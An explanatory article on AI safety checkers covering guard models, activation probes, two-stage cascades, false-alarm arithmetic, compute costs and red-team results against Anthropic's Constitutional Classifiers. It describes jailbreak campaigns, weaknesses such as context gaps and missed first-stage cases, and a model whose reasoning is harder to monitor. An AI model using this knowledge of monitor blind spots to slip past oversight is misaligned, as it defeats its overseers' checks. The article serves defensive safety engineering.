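# Large safety checkers, and when to leave simple cases to small ones

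## What a safety checker does and what it costs

A safety checker is a program that judges the safety of a user's request, an AI system's answer, or an action the system is about to take. Companies that offer large language models to the public run checkers alongside the generator, the model that produces the answers and actions. Training a generator to refuse dangerous requests never fully succeeds, and some users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get it to answer anyway. A checker can be as simple as a list of forbidden patterns or as elaborate as a language model nearly as capable as the generator. A provider that runs an elaborate checker on every message pays for each check, though almost all messages are harmless. Many systems therefore let a small, cheap checker clear the simple cases and keep the large one for the rest. Whether that is wise depends on what mistakes the checkers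 make and how much they cost.

### The path of one request

When a user asks a chatbot a question about chemistry, a checker can read the question along with the earlier conversation and block it before the generator starts. If the question passes, the generator writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most chat services show the tokens as they come. A checker that waits for the finished answer is then too late to keep the user from seeing it, unless the service holds the text back.

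*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two checkers used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One read the request. The other estimated, after every token of the answer, how likely the whole answer was to turn out harmful, and the service stopped the answer as soon as that estimate passed a set limit. This usually happened early enough. Of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 already contained harmful material when they were stopped, according to the language model that graded them. The method also depends on the serving software stopping the answer promptly. In an earlier test, a fault in that software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the checker had flagged the answer.

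An answer can also look harmless by itself but harmful when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's pair of checkers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then checks the answer together with it, a batch of tokens at a time.

An agent is a generator that uses tools to run code, send messages and change files. A service can cut off a paragraph halfway, but it often cannot take back a sent message, so the checker must also judge each of an agent's actions before it runs. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes an agent checker that outputs only a single token, allow or block.

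A service can respond to a flag by blocking, by showing the user a warning and carrying on, or by escalating the case, which means sending it to a better checker or a person. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives the example of a service that automatically blocks a request for help with a cyberattack when the checker is confident, and passes a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human queue. A service can also review afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the company runs some of its slower checks in parallel with the conversation, so that the user does not wait and the company can still step in. However, late review cannot prevent the first harmful answer.

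### Kinds of checker

Rules, which match patterns in the text, need the least computation of any checker, but they cannot distinguish a chemistry lesson from instructions for a weapon. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) leaves phone numbers, card numbers and tax identifiers to rules because those have a fixed format.

A small encoder classifier reads the whole text in one pass and returns a score for each label, without generating a written answer. Model size is measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the encoders that Minko and colleagues compare have between 86 and 209 million. Many do one narrow job, such as detecting attempts to override a model's instructions.

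Guard models are language models trained specifically as safety checkers, and most have about 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests several of the best-known: the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma (2 billion), IBM's Granite Guardian (2 billion), and WildGuard (7 billion), from the research institute AllenAI. A guard model typically writes a short verdict, sometimes with the category of harm.

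Large reasoning models write out an argument before they decide. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, comes in versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters and takes a written policy as input along with the case, so developers can change the policy by editing the text. An ordinary classifier is not given the policy. It learns what the policy probably allows from thousands of labelled examples, and developers have to train it again when the policy changes.

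An activation probe is a very small classifier that has no model of its own and instead reads the numbers the generator computes internally while it writes, so most of the computation it relies on is already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter generator needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter checker needs about 8 billion.

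"Small" and "large" mean little outside a particular system. OpenAI calls both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard small compared with its flagship models. Minko and colleagues count any model with at least 7 billion parameters as large. Cunningham and colleagues label a checker built from Claude Haiku 4.5 "small" in their comparison of classifiers, but in their final system the same checker uses more compute than the probe it is paired with.

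### Counting errors

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its checker catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The 5 dangerous requests that got through are misses, or false negatives. The 1,000 or so harmless requests that the checker flagged are false alarms, or false positives. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the checker flags, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of dangerous requests that it catches, here 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here only 95 out of about 1,095, or 8.7%. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.16 in this example.

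Precision is low here because dangerous requests are rare, not because the checker is bad. On a test set of 100 dangerous and 100 harmless requests, the same checker would still catch 95 of the dangerous ones and raise almost no false alarms, for a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of 0.97. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, makes this point about its own balanced test sets, and so also computes precision on the assumption that 1, 5 or 10% of the traffic is harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through lower rates for defences against impersonation and fraud. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 0.1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4% if one interaction in a thousand is an attack, compared with one in ten thousand in the example above. A high published F1 is therefore of little use for predicting how many of a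 service's flags will be wrong, unless one also knows the false-alarm rate and how common dangerous requests are.

Most checkers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the checker blocks or escalates. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) let an answer y through if S(y) ≤ τ and withhold it otherwise, where S is the score and τ the threshold. Lowering τ catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's first prototype, which its developers tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. That version, which they also trained on additional harmless material, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

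The example's false-alarm rate of 0.1% is within reach of a narrow, carefully tuned checker. The latest system of Cunningham and colleagues, which looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of real queries in a month-long trial. Keeping recall at 95% with so few false alarms is much harder. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a fine-tuned safety classifier that caught only 40.0% of unsafe text, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Guard models that check for many kinds of harm raise even more false alarms. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured a false-alarm rate of 4.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which missed 34.5% of unsafe items, and 13.1% for WildGuard, which missed 10.9%. At WildGuard's rate, a million requests would produce about 131,000 false alarms. Its rate on everyday traffic is probably lower, because test sets often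 contain harmless items that resemble dangerous ones, but it would have to be more than 100 times lower to match the example.

### Three costs

Checking uses computation, mostly for reading. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that the generator took in an average of about 19,300 tokens and produced 607. A checker has to read nearly all of these to give a one-word verdict. Their two checkers, built on a smaller model than the one they guarded, added 23.7% to the larger model's running cost. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning, done by an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, used up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches.

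Checking also makes the user wait, and the wait is much longer when the checker writes out its reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) compares three checkers of 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3, which writes about three tokens, takes 29 milliseconds. A model that reasons internally takes 57 milliseconds, and GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out, takes 792 milliseconds. Kuamr and colleagues, who work for a guardrail vendor and include its product in their tests, found waits from under 0.1 seconds for small classifiers to over 8 seconds for general-purpose models told to reason step by step.

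Such timings are hard to compare across papers. Minko and colleagues measured WildGuard at 744 milliseconds per request, while *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for a group of guard models that includes WildGuard, even though it used a weaker graphics card. The most likely explanation is that the slower figure covers the model writing its full output and the faster one covers a single pass.

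Delay does not shrink in proportion to the checker's size either. *Exstill* (2026), a report by the designers of a chip for small models, found that a model sixteen times smaller than another produced tokens only about three times as fast on the same general-purpose chip, because each token takes some fixed time regardless of the model's size. The designers have a reason to favor their own chip, but they took this measurement on standard hardware and software. Replacing a large checker with a small one can therefore save a lot of computation but proportionally less time.

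A safety checker also burdens users when its false alarms lead the service to refuse harmless requests. Faster hardware doesn't reduce this burden, which depends on the checker's threshold and on what the service does with flagged requests. A thousand false alarms annoy 1,000 users if the service refuses the requests, but add only a small computing cost if a better checker reviews them instead.

### Checking every token and every action

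A single check at the end of an answer delays it by the length of that check. *SentGuard* (2026) analyzes the delay from checking each sentence instead. If the generator stops and waits for each verdict, the total delay is the number of sentences multiplied by the time per check. With the paper's averages of 16 sentences and 36 milliseconds per check, the delay grows from 36 to 576 milliseconds. The generator can instead write the next sentence while the checker processes the last one. Sentences average ten tokens, so as long as the generator needs more than 3.6 milliseconds per token, the checker keeps up and only the final check adds delay.

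A checker that scores every token has much less time to finish without delaying the answer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the checker's time per decision by the generator's time per token. If the result is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. The paper's two generators, versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, take 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds per token. The checker in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes 22.2 milliseconds per token, so at these speeds it would easily keep up with the larger generator but not the smaller one. A 607-token answer from the smaller generator would take about 13 seconds to reach the user instead of 6. *HaloGuard 2.0* also reports 0.37 milliseconds per token for a checker that serves 64 conversations at once, but that figure measures computation per conversation, and each user still waits 23.7 milliseconds for each score.

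Lighter designs reduce the delay but don't eliminate it. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or 2.4 seconds over an answer of 1,024 tokens. *Kelp* (2025), which has 20 million parameters and runs inside the generator, adds less than half a millisecond per token.

If the checker starts from scratch each time, computation grows even faster than delay. On the average Claude.ai exchange, rereading everything after each of the 607 output tokens would mean processing about 11.9 million tokens instead of 20,000. Developers avoid this by storing (caching) the checker's intermediate results, so that it processes only the new token each time.

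Agents raise the same problem over longer runs. The checker in *Persona Guardrail* typically answers in 19 to 25 milliseconds, so an agent that takes 200 actions waits up to about 5 seconds in total. In the measurements, the checker reads at most 4,096 tokens. This limits the computation each check needs, but an early step may no longer be in the checker's input when a later one makes it look suspicious. False alarms also accumulate. If the false alarm rate were 0.1% per action and errors were independent, 200 harmless actions would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one.

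### Three positions

Some providers and researchers think a large checker should examine every case despite these costs. Others prefer a cascade, in which a small checker examines every case and sends only the suspicious ones to a large checker. Still others think small checkers can do the job alone if they are trained well for it.

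## Why large models came to do the checking

The case for having a large checker examine everything rests on four premises:

1. Whether a text is harmful depends on its context and on what the user intends.
2. Safety policies change faster than developers can retrain a classifier.
3. A checker has to understand whatever the generator can express.
4. Larger models do these things better than smaller ones.

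Someone who accepts all four premises will want a checker about as capable as the generator, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have built such checkers. But each premise can be disputed, and much of the evidence against them comes from the same two companies.

### Context and intent

OpenAI offers developers a policy on dangerous activities among teenagers, reproduced in its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which they can give to a checker along with the text to judge. The policy allows a user to ask why a viral challenge is dangerous but not to urge others to try it. Both messages name the challenge, so a checker that relies only on the name will get one of them wrong. The checker has to identify the message's purpose, and in a long conversation the evidence for that may be many messages earlier.

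Judging an answer in context depends first on what the checker gets to read. A small model that sees the whole conversation may do better than a large one that sees only the last answer. The need for context therefore doesn't quite show that a checker must have broad knowledge and a good grasp of language, though supporters of large checkers infer that it does. Some context isn't in the conversation at all. If a toxicology student and a poisoner send the same question, no checker of any size can tell them apart by reading it.

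Meta introduced language models as safety checkers in 2023 with Llama Guard, according to *GLiGuard* (2026). Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers set the precedent for using a checker as large as the generator. To build them, Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote requests and answers for every category, harmful and harmless. The researchers filtered out its accidental refusals, added translated and reworded versions of the examples, and trained the checkers on the result.

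The checkers in the first prototype were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. About 183 actively took part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody got all ten test questions answered with one method. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have offered it to the public.

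For the next version, Sharma and colleagues switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and greatly expanded the list of harmless categories. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% without checkers to 4.4% with them. The checkers added 23.7% to running costs. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's announcement of the system describes as not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. The system held for five days, but by the end four participants had got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because they got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough.

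Later tests found a weakness in the design itself. In some exchanges, neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compared the separate request and answer checkers with a single classifier that read the whole exchange. They set the thresholds of both systems so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. They paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

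| | Separate checkers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the request | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Model that reads the answer | a smaller internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5, with the request |
| Generator guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
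| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |
| Refusals in real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the rate of vulnerabilities and also refused fewer real requests, so the improvement did not come from being stricter. It needed no special training. The researchers let their ordinary request checker keep reading while the generator answered.

Still, two vulnerabilities are very few to base a rate on. If both systems were equally easy to break and every query were an independent attempt, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier was harder to break, though this is based on even fewer cases. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate checkers could get all eight questions answered at half detail, and they took an average of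 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The two systems also guarded different generators. Cunningham and colleagues do not think this matters much, because in the earlier work the whole system's strength depended mostly on its checkers. That is plausible, but Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 may differ in how often they refuse on their own and in how well they answer under attack, and either difference would change the count.

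A more serious problem for the argument from context is that the model reading the answer was now larger, as well as able to see the request. Its size accounted for the additional 50% in compute. The comparison is therefore good evidence for combining more context with a larger model, but it doesn't show how much a small exchange classifier would have achieved. Anthropic soon brought the compute down by putting a lighter checker in front, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains.

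### Policies that change

A conventional classifier can learn the wrong rule because it is trained only on labelled examples. Suppose a gaming forum bans posts that teach people to cheat but allows complaints about cheaters. Moderators label several thousand old posts, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. If most of the banned posts mention a particular cheating program, the classifier may learn to flag the program's name, and so flag complaints that mention it too. If the forum later bans the sale of cheats as well, the moderators have to collect and label sales posts and train the classifier again. When a kind of harm is new, there may be hardly any examples to collect.

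To get around this, OpenAI built Safety Reasoner, which reasons from the written policy to a verdict. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the correct judgment of human experts. So Safety Reasoner learned from human labels too, but it was given the policy during training. It learned how to get from a written rule to a verdict, and it can do this with rules that weren't in its training.

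OpenAI can now change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and uses a lot of compute to apply them carefully, then adjusts them as it learns more about the actual risks. As a result, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. Anthropic reported 23.7% for its checkers, but that was relative to the generator's compute alone, and as a share of the total it is about 19%. The two systems do different amounts of work with that compute. Anthropic's checked every exchange, but only for one kind of weapons information, while OpenAI's Safety Reasoner covers many kinds of harm and, in fields such as biology, checks only what a small topic filter passes on.

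In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that take the same approach and that anyone can download. They are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's general-purpose open models. OpenAI's guide recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and four to six short borderline examples. The method therefore still uses labelled examples, but a handful is enough to start with. Developers can also set how long the model reasons and have it name the rule it applied.

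OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these models with Safety Reasoner, the untuned gpt-oss models, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The first test gives each model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The other two tests use public data: a moderation set OpenAI published in 2022, and ToxicChat, which consists of what users typed to an open-source chatbot.

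| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

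The scoring partly explains the low numbers in the first column. If each item came with five policies and errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 88% of the time would get all five right on about 52% of items. Even so, the best checker in the table often gets at least one policy wrong. On the public sets, the leading models are within about two points of each other, and part of what remains may be disagreement over definitions, since ToxicChat's labellers were not applying OpenAI's policies.

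OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard does by reasoning from a policy, so a dedicated classifier may be the better choice for more complex risks. Reasoning from a policy is therefore most useful when a risk is new or a developer has few examples, and its advantage may disappear once examples have accumulated. Second, the models take too much time and computation to run easily on all of a platform's content.

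According to the guide, policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page, although the models can still give reasonable results at around 10,000. Each additional policy in the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy. The written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how the policy led to the verdict. The OpenAI evaluation warns that it can contain invented rules found in neither the developer's policy nor OpenAI's own.

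Researchers can test directly whether a model follows a new policy or falls back on what it learned in training. *SingGuard* (2026) does this with items that are normally safe but that the policy in force forbids. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that also reads images, correctly flagged 38.0% of these items with 8 billion parameters and 40.6% with 32 billion. Related Qwen3 models that reason before answering flagged 49.2% and 51.8% at the same sizes. Making the model four times larger added 2.6 points in both cases, while switching to the reasoning models added 11.2. SingGuard's own model, trained for this task, reached 57.0% in its slower mode. None of these results is good, and they suggest that a checker of any size, given a new rule, can still often apply the old one.

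Small checkers can now apply written policies too. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that takes the moderation criteria as a plain-language question and answers yes or no in a single pass. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts a custom policy and can write out its reasoning when an operator needs to review the decision. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) aims to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay. Its model, also with 4 billion parameters, compresses its reasoning into ten internal steps that are never written out, then gives a short verdict that points to the violated clause. The paper reports an average accuracy of 84.5% on policy tests, at about eleven times the speed of a model of the same size that reasons in words.

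These developers are reporting on their own products, and a small policy reader can need more computation than its size suggests. When *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the content policy of the social network Bluesky, Shieldstral had to read each post ten times, once for each of the policy's ten harm labels. That takes roughly as much computation as one pass through a model with 30 billion parameters. Still, the argument that changing policies require a large checker is clearly weaker than it was in 2025.

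Anthropic's method also weakens the argument that retraining makes policy changes slow. Its checkers do not read the constitution while they work, so they must be retrained when the policy changes. But the slow part of retraining used to be collecting and labelling examples by hand, and a language model can write new examples from an amended constitution. Sharma and colleagues used this approach to adapt their checkers quickly whenever they noticed a weakness.

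### Understanding what the generator writes

A checker cannot judge a text that it cannot understand. Frontier models write in dozens of languages and in the notation of specialised sciences, and a checker that knows these less well will fail to understand some answers that make sense to the user. The gap between large and small models is widest in these languages and notations. OpenAI tested both gpt-oss-safeguard models on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model beat the smaller by 3.4 points in Spanish (85.3% to 81.9%), by 7.6 in Yoruba and by 9.2 in Swahili. These scores measure how well the models answer questions, and OpenAI cautions against treating them as a measure of how well the models classify text. A checker that understands Swahili less well will probably also judge it less well, but the size of the effect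 could be quite different.

The usual reply is that recognising a dangerous answer takes less ability than writing one, just as a customs officer can recognise a bomb in a suitcase without being able to make one. Anthropic relied on something like this when it guarded Opus 4 with a checker built from the much smaller Haiku 3.5. An answer that the checker can't follow may also be less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions under two of the attacks that had got past the separate checkers, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other.

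How reassuring this is depends on the difference between those two numbers. One attack reduced the generator's ability much more than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find methods that reduce it even less. A generator that gets better at expressing itself in unusual ways would lose less ability, and its checker would have to improve along with it. The text a checker reads can also become less informative for other reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*).

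### Whether larger checkers are better

The most direct evidence that size helps comes from an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who trained checkers from five models of different sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same amount of data and the same training settings. At a fixed rate of false alarms, larger checkers caught more attacks. Larger request checkers also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack that were not in their training data. This second result may matter more to a provider, because attackers will keep looking for methods that the checker has not seen.

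But the experiment held training constant, while developers can vary it. Sharma and colleagues also compared their trained Haiku checkers with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they only instructed to act as a checker, using plain instructions, step-by-step reasoning or 32 worked examples. The Haiku checkers stopped more jailbreaks than Sonnet did with any of these methods, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. More training data and more varied rewording of the examples improved the Haiku checkers further.

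The OpenAI results show the same pattern. Fine-tuning raised the 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy on several policies at once from 32.1% to 43.6%, and its F1 on the 2022 set from 78.7% to 82.9%. Among the fine-tuned models, going from 20 to 120 billion parameters added 2.7 points to the first score and nothing to the second, and the larger model did slightly worse on ToxicChat. The smaller one also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on several policies at once, which OpenAI calls surprising. *GLiGuard* reports that an encoder 23 to 90 times smaller than the guard models it was compared with came within 1.7 F1 points of the best of them at judging requests.

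Most of these F1 scores come from standard test sets, whose cases are seldom as hard as those a determined attacker would produce. In Sharma and colleagues' size experiment, which used attacks, larger checkers consistently did better. A small, well-trained checker may therefore do as well as a large one on most traffic but worse on the few exchanges that matter most.

If so, the four premises give good reasons to use a large checker for hard cases, unfamiliar attacks and policies too new to have produced many examples. To justify running it on everything, as their defenders want, they would also have to show that no cheaper checker can identify those cases.

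## Sending only suspicious cases to the large checker

Supporters of a cascade claim only that few cases are hard, so they can agree that large checkers judge hard cases better. A request for a pancake recipe or a spreadsheet formula is easy to check, and a large model will reach the same verdict as a small one at many times the cost.

### Why the first stage can be weak

A false alarm does far less harm when it sends a request to a better checker than when it makes the service refuse the request. If a lone checker flagged 10% of the 1,000,000 requests in the earlier example, the service would refuse about 100,000 of them, which no provider could accept. If a first stage flags 10%, those requests only go to a better checker, whose threshold determines how many the service refuses. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect a cheap and fairly weak model to be good enough for the first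 stage.

The gain in recall can be large. Suppose a weak checker's scores for harmless requests form a bell curve, and its scores for dangerous requests form another of the same width, centred 3.6 standard deviations higher. With a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the checker catches 70% of dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold until it flags 10% of harmless requests raises that to 99%. To catch 99% with only 0.1% false alarms, a checker working alone would need curves 5.4 standard deviations apart, which takes a much better model. Real scores don't fit such neat curves, and attackers look for dangerous requests that score low, so a real first stage may gain much less.

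The low threshold is also necessary because the second stage never checks the requests that the first stage clears, so it cannot correct the mistake when one of them is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their own red-teaming data, and accepted however many harmless exchanges it also flagged.

### The cost per case

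Let c1 be the cost of running the first stage on a case, c2 the cost of running the second stage, and e the escalation rate. Every case costs c1, and a share e of the cases costs c2 as well, so the average cost per case is

C = c1 + e·c2.

A provider that runs the second stage on everything pays c2 per case. The cascade is cheaper if c1 + e·c2 < c2, which after dividing by c2 and rearranging becomes

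e < 1 − c1/c2.

If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 67% of cases. If the first stage costs a tenth as much, the limit is 90%. So a cascade loses money only if its first stage costs nearly as much as the second or clears few cases.

So breaking even is easy, but the cascade always costs at least c1 per case, because the first stage runs on every case. If c1 is a third of c2, the cascade can be at most three times cheaper than the large checker, however few cases the first stage escalates. Saving more than that requires a cheaper first stage.

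The formula assumes that escalated cases are as long as the others. They may be longer, because a long technical conversation gives a checker more to flag. If they are twice as long, the second term doubles. The average wait follows a similar formula, t1 + e·t2, where t1 and t2 are the times the two stages need. Most users wait only t1, but those whose cases are escalated wait t1 + t2, which is longer than if the large checker had read everything from the start.

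The formula also shows how much a provider can spend on the second stage. With a fixed budget of B per case, it can afford a second stage that costs (B − c1)/e per escalated case. If the first stage costs almost nothing and escalates 5% of cases, the second stage can cost 20 times as much as the most expensive checker the provider could afford to run on every case. This may be the best argument against using a large checker on everything, since the same money could pay for a much larger one on the hard cases.

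### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two language models, both exchange classifiers, to guard Claude Opus 4. The first stage was an internal Anthropic model with about a third of the size and cost of the second, which they fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the second stage's threshold so that this classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

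About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Putting this into the formula gives

C = 0.33·c2 + 0.10·c2 = 0.43·c2,

and the first stage's share of the total is 0.33/0.43, or 77%, which is the figure the researchers report. Anthropic was spending about three quarters of its checking budget on the first look, mostly at conversations with nothing wrong in them. Halving the escalation rate would have lowered the cost only from 0.43 to 0.38 of c2.

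The paper reports a larger saving. Its new system needed 5.4 times less computation than the earlier exchange classifier, which was built from Claude Haiku 3.5. Most of that saving came from replacing the classifier. The newer second-stage model, with improvements to the software that runs it, used three times less computation even without the first stage. That leaves a factor of 5.4/3 = 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula predicts 1/0.43 = 2.3. Rounding in the published figures or longer-than-average escalated exchanges could explain the gap. Either way, a provider that already had the newer classifier would save about half its checking computation by adding the first stage, rather than the four fifths implied by the 5.4-fold reduction.

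### A first stage that is almost free

For the production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers replaced the first-stage model with an activation probe. As the generator processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its activations. The probe joins the lists from all layers into one long vector ψ and computes a weighted sum,

z = W·ψ + b,

where training has fixed the weights W and the constant b. The result z is a logit, a score that is positive when the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not. The probe does nothing else, which is why it costs so little.

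A single alarming word in a harmless sentence can make these scores spike. In training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, which worked better than much shorter or longer windows. If fifteen of the tokens score −1 and one scores +8, the average is about −0.4, and the probe still treats the text as harmless. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead. It gives the newest score a fixed share of the weight and the previous average the rest, so it stores only one number between tokens.

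Training the probe raised a harder problem, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange but the probe has to score every token. An exchange that ends with instructions for a nerve agent may begin with two paragraphs of ordinary chemistry, and the same two paragraphs may open an exchange that stays harmless. An ordinary loss function, which is the penalty for wrong scores that training tries to reduce, would pull the probe towards "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. The probe would end up giving harmless text about a 50% probability of being harmful.

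To avoid this, the researchers weighted the penalty at each token by the probe's own score there:

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(s_t)), where w_t = exp(s_t/T) / Σ exp(s_u/T).

Here s_t is the smoothed score at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens u. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The function σ turns a score into a probability, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the standard penalty for a probability far from the label. The temperature T controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

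If an exchange has three smoothed scores of −4, −4 and +2, the third token gets 99.5% of the weight and the other two share the rest. If the exchange is labelled "harmful", the probe is barely penalized for scoring the first two tokens as harmless. If it is labelled "harmless", nearly all of the penalty comes from the false alarm on the third token. This weighting suits a checker that runs while the answer is being written, because a false alarm at any token can cut off the rest of the answer.

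Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4, with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks had not been used in training. The smoothing and the weighting each improved the probe, and it worked best with both. About 1.4% of attacks got past it when it read all of the generator's layers, and more did when it read fewer. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, it stopped more attacks than the first-stage model of the earlier cascade and almost as many as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions. That would be a serious fault if the probe were the only checker, but it is acceptable in a first stage because a second checker reviews the flagged cases.

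The probe learned to reproduce the probabilities from a large checker, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on plain harmful-or-harmless labels from the synthetic data worked about as well.

When the smoothed score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The second stage doesn't simply overrule the first. The system adds up their scores:

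z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

Suppose for illustration that the system blocks every answer whose weighted sum is above zero. If the probe gives +3 and the classifier −2, the sum is 0.75 and the system blocks the answer, although the classifier, the larger checker, rated it harmless. If the classifier gives −5 instead, the sum is −0.6 and the answer goes through.

The probe gets slightly more than half the weight, though it needs less compute, because it and the Haiku 4.5 classifier make different mistakes. On the red-team exchanges, their rankings of cases agreed less than those of the two text-reading classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text readers, even though the second pair needs more compute. The researchers chose each pair's best weights on the same attacks they used to compare the pairs, which makes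 every result look a little better than it should. But equal weights did almost as well for the winning pair, so its lead probably doesn't depend on that choice.

### Where the further saving comes from

With a probe in front, c1 is close to zero, so the total compute is little more than e·c2. In production the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which gives 0.055·c2. The two-stage system used 0.43·c2, nearly 8 times as much, which is consistent with the researchers' reported figure of roughly 8.

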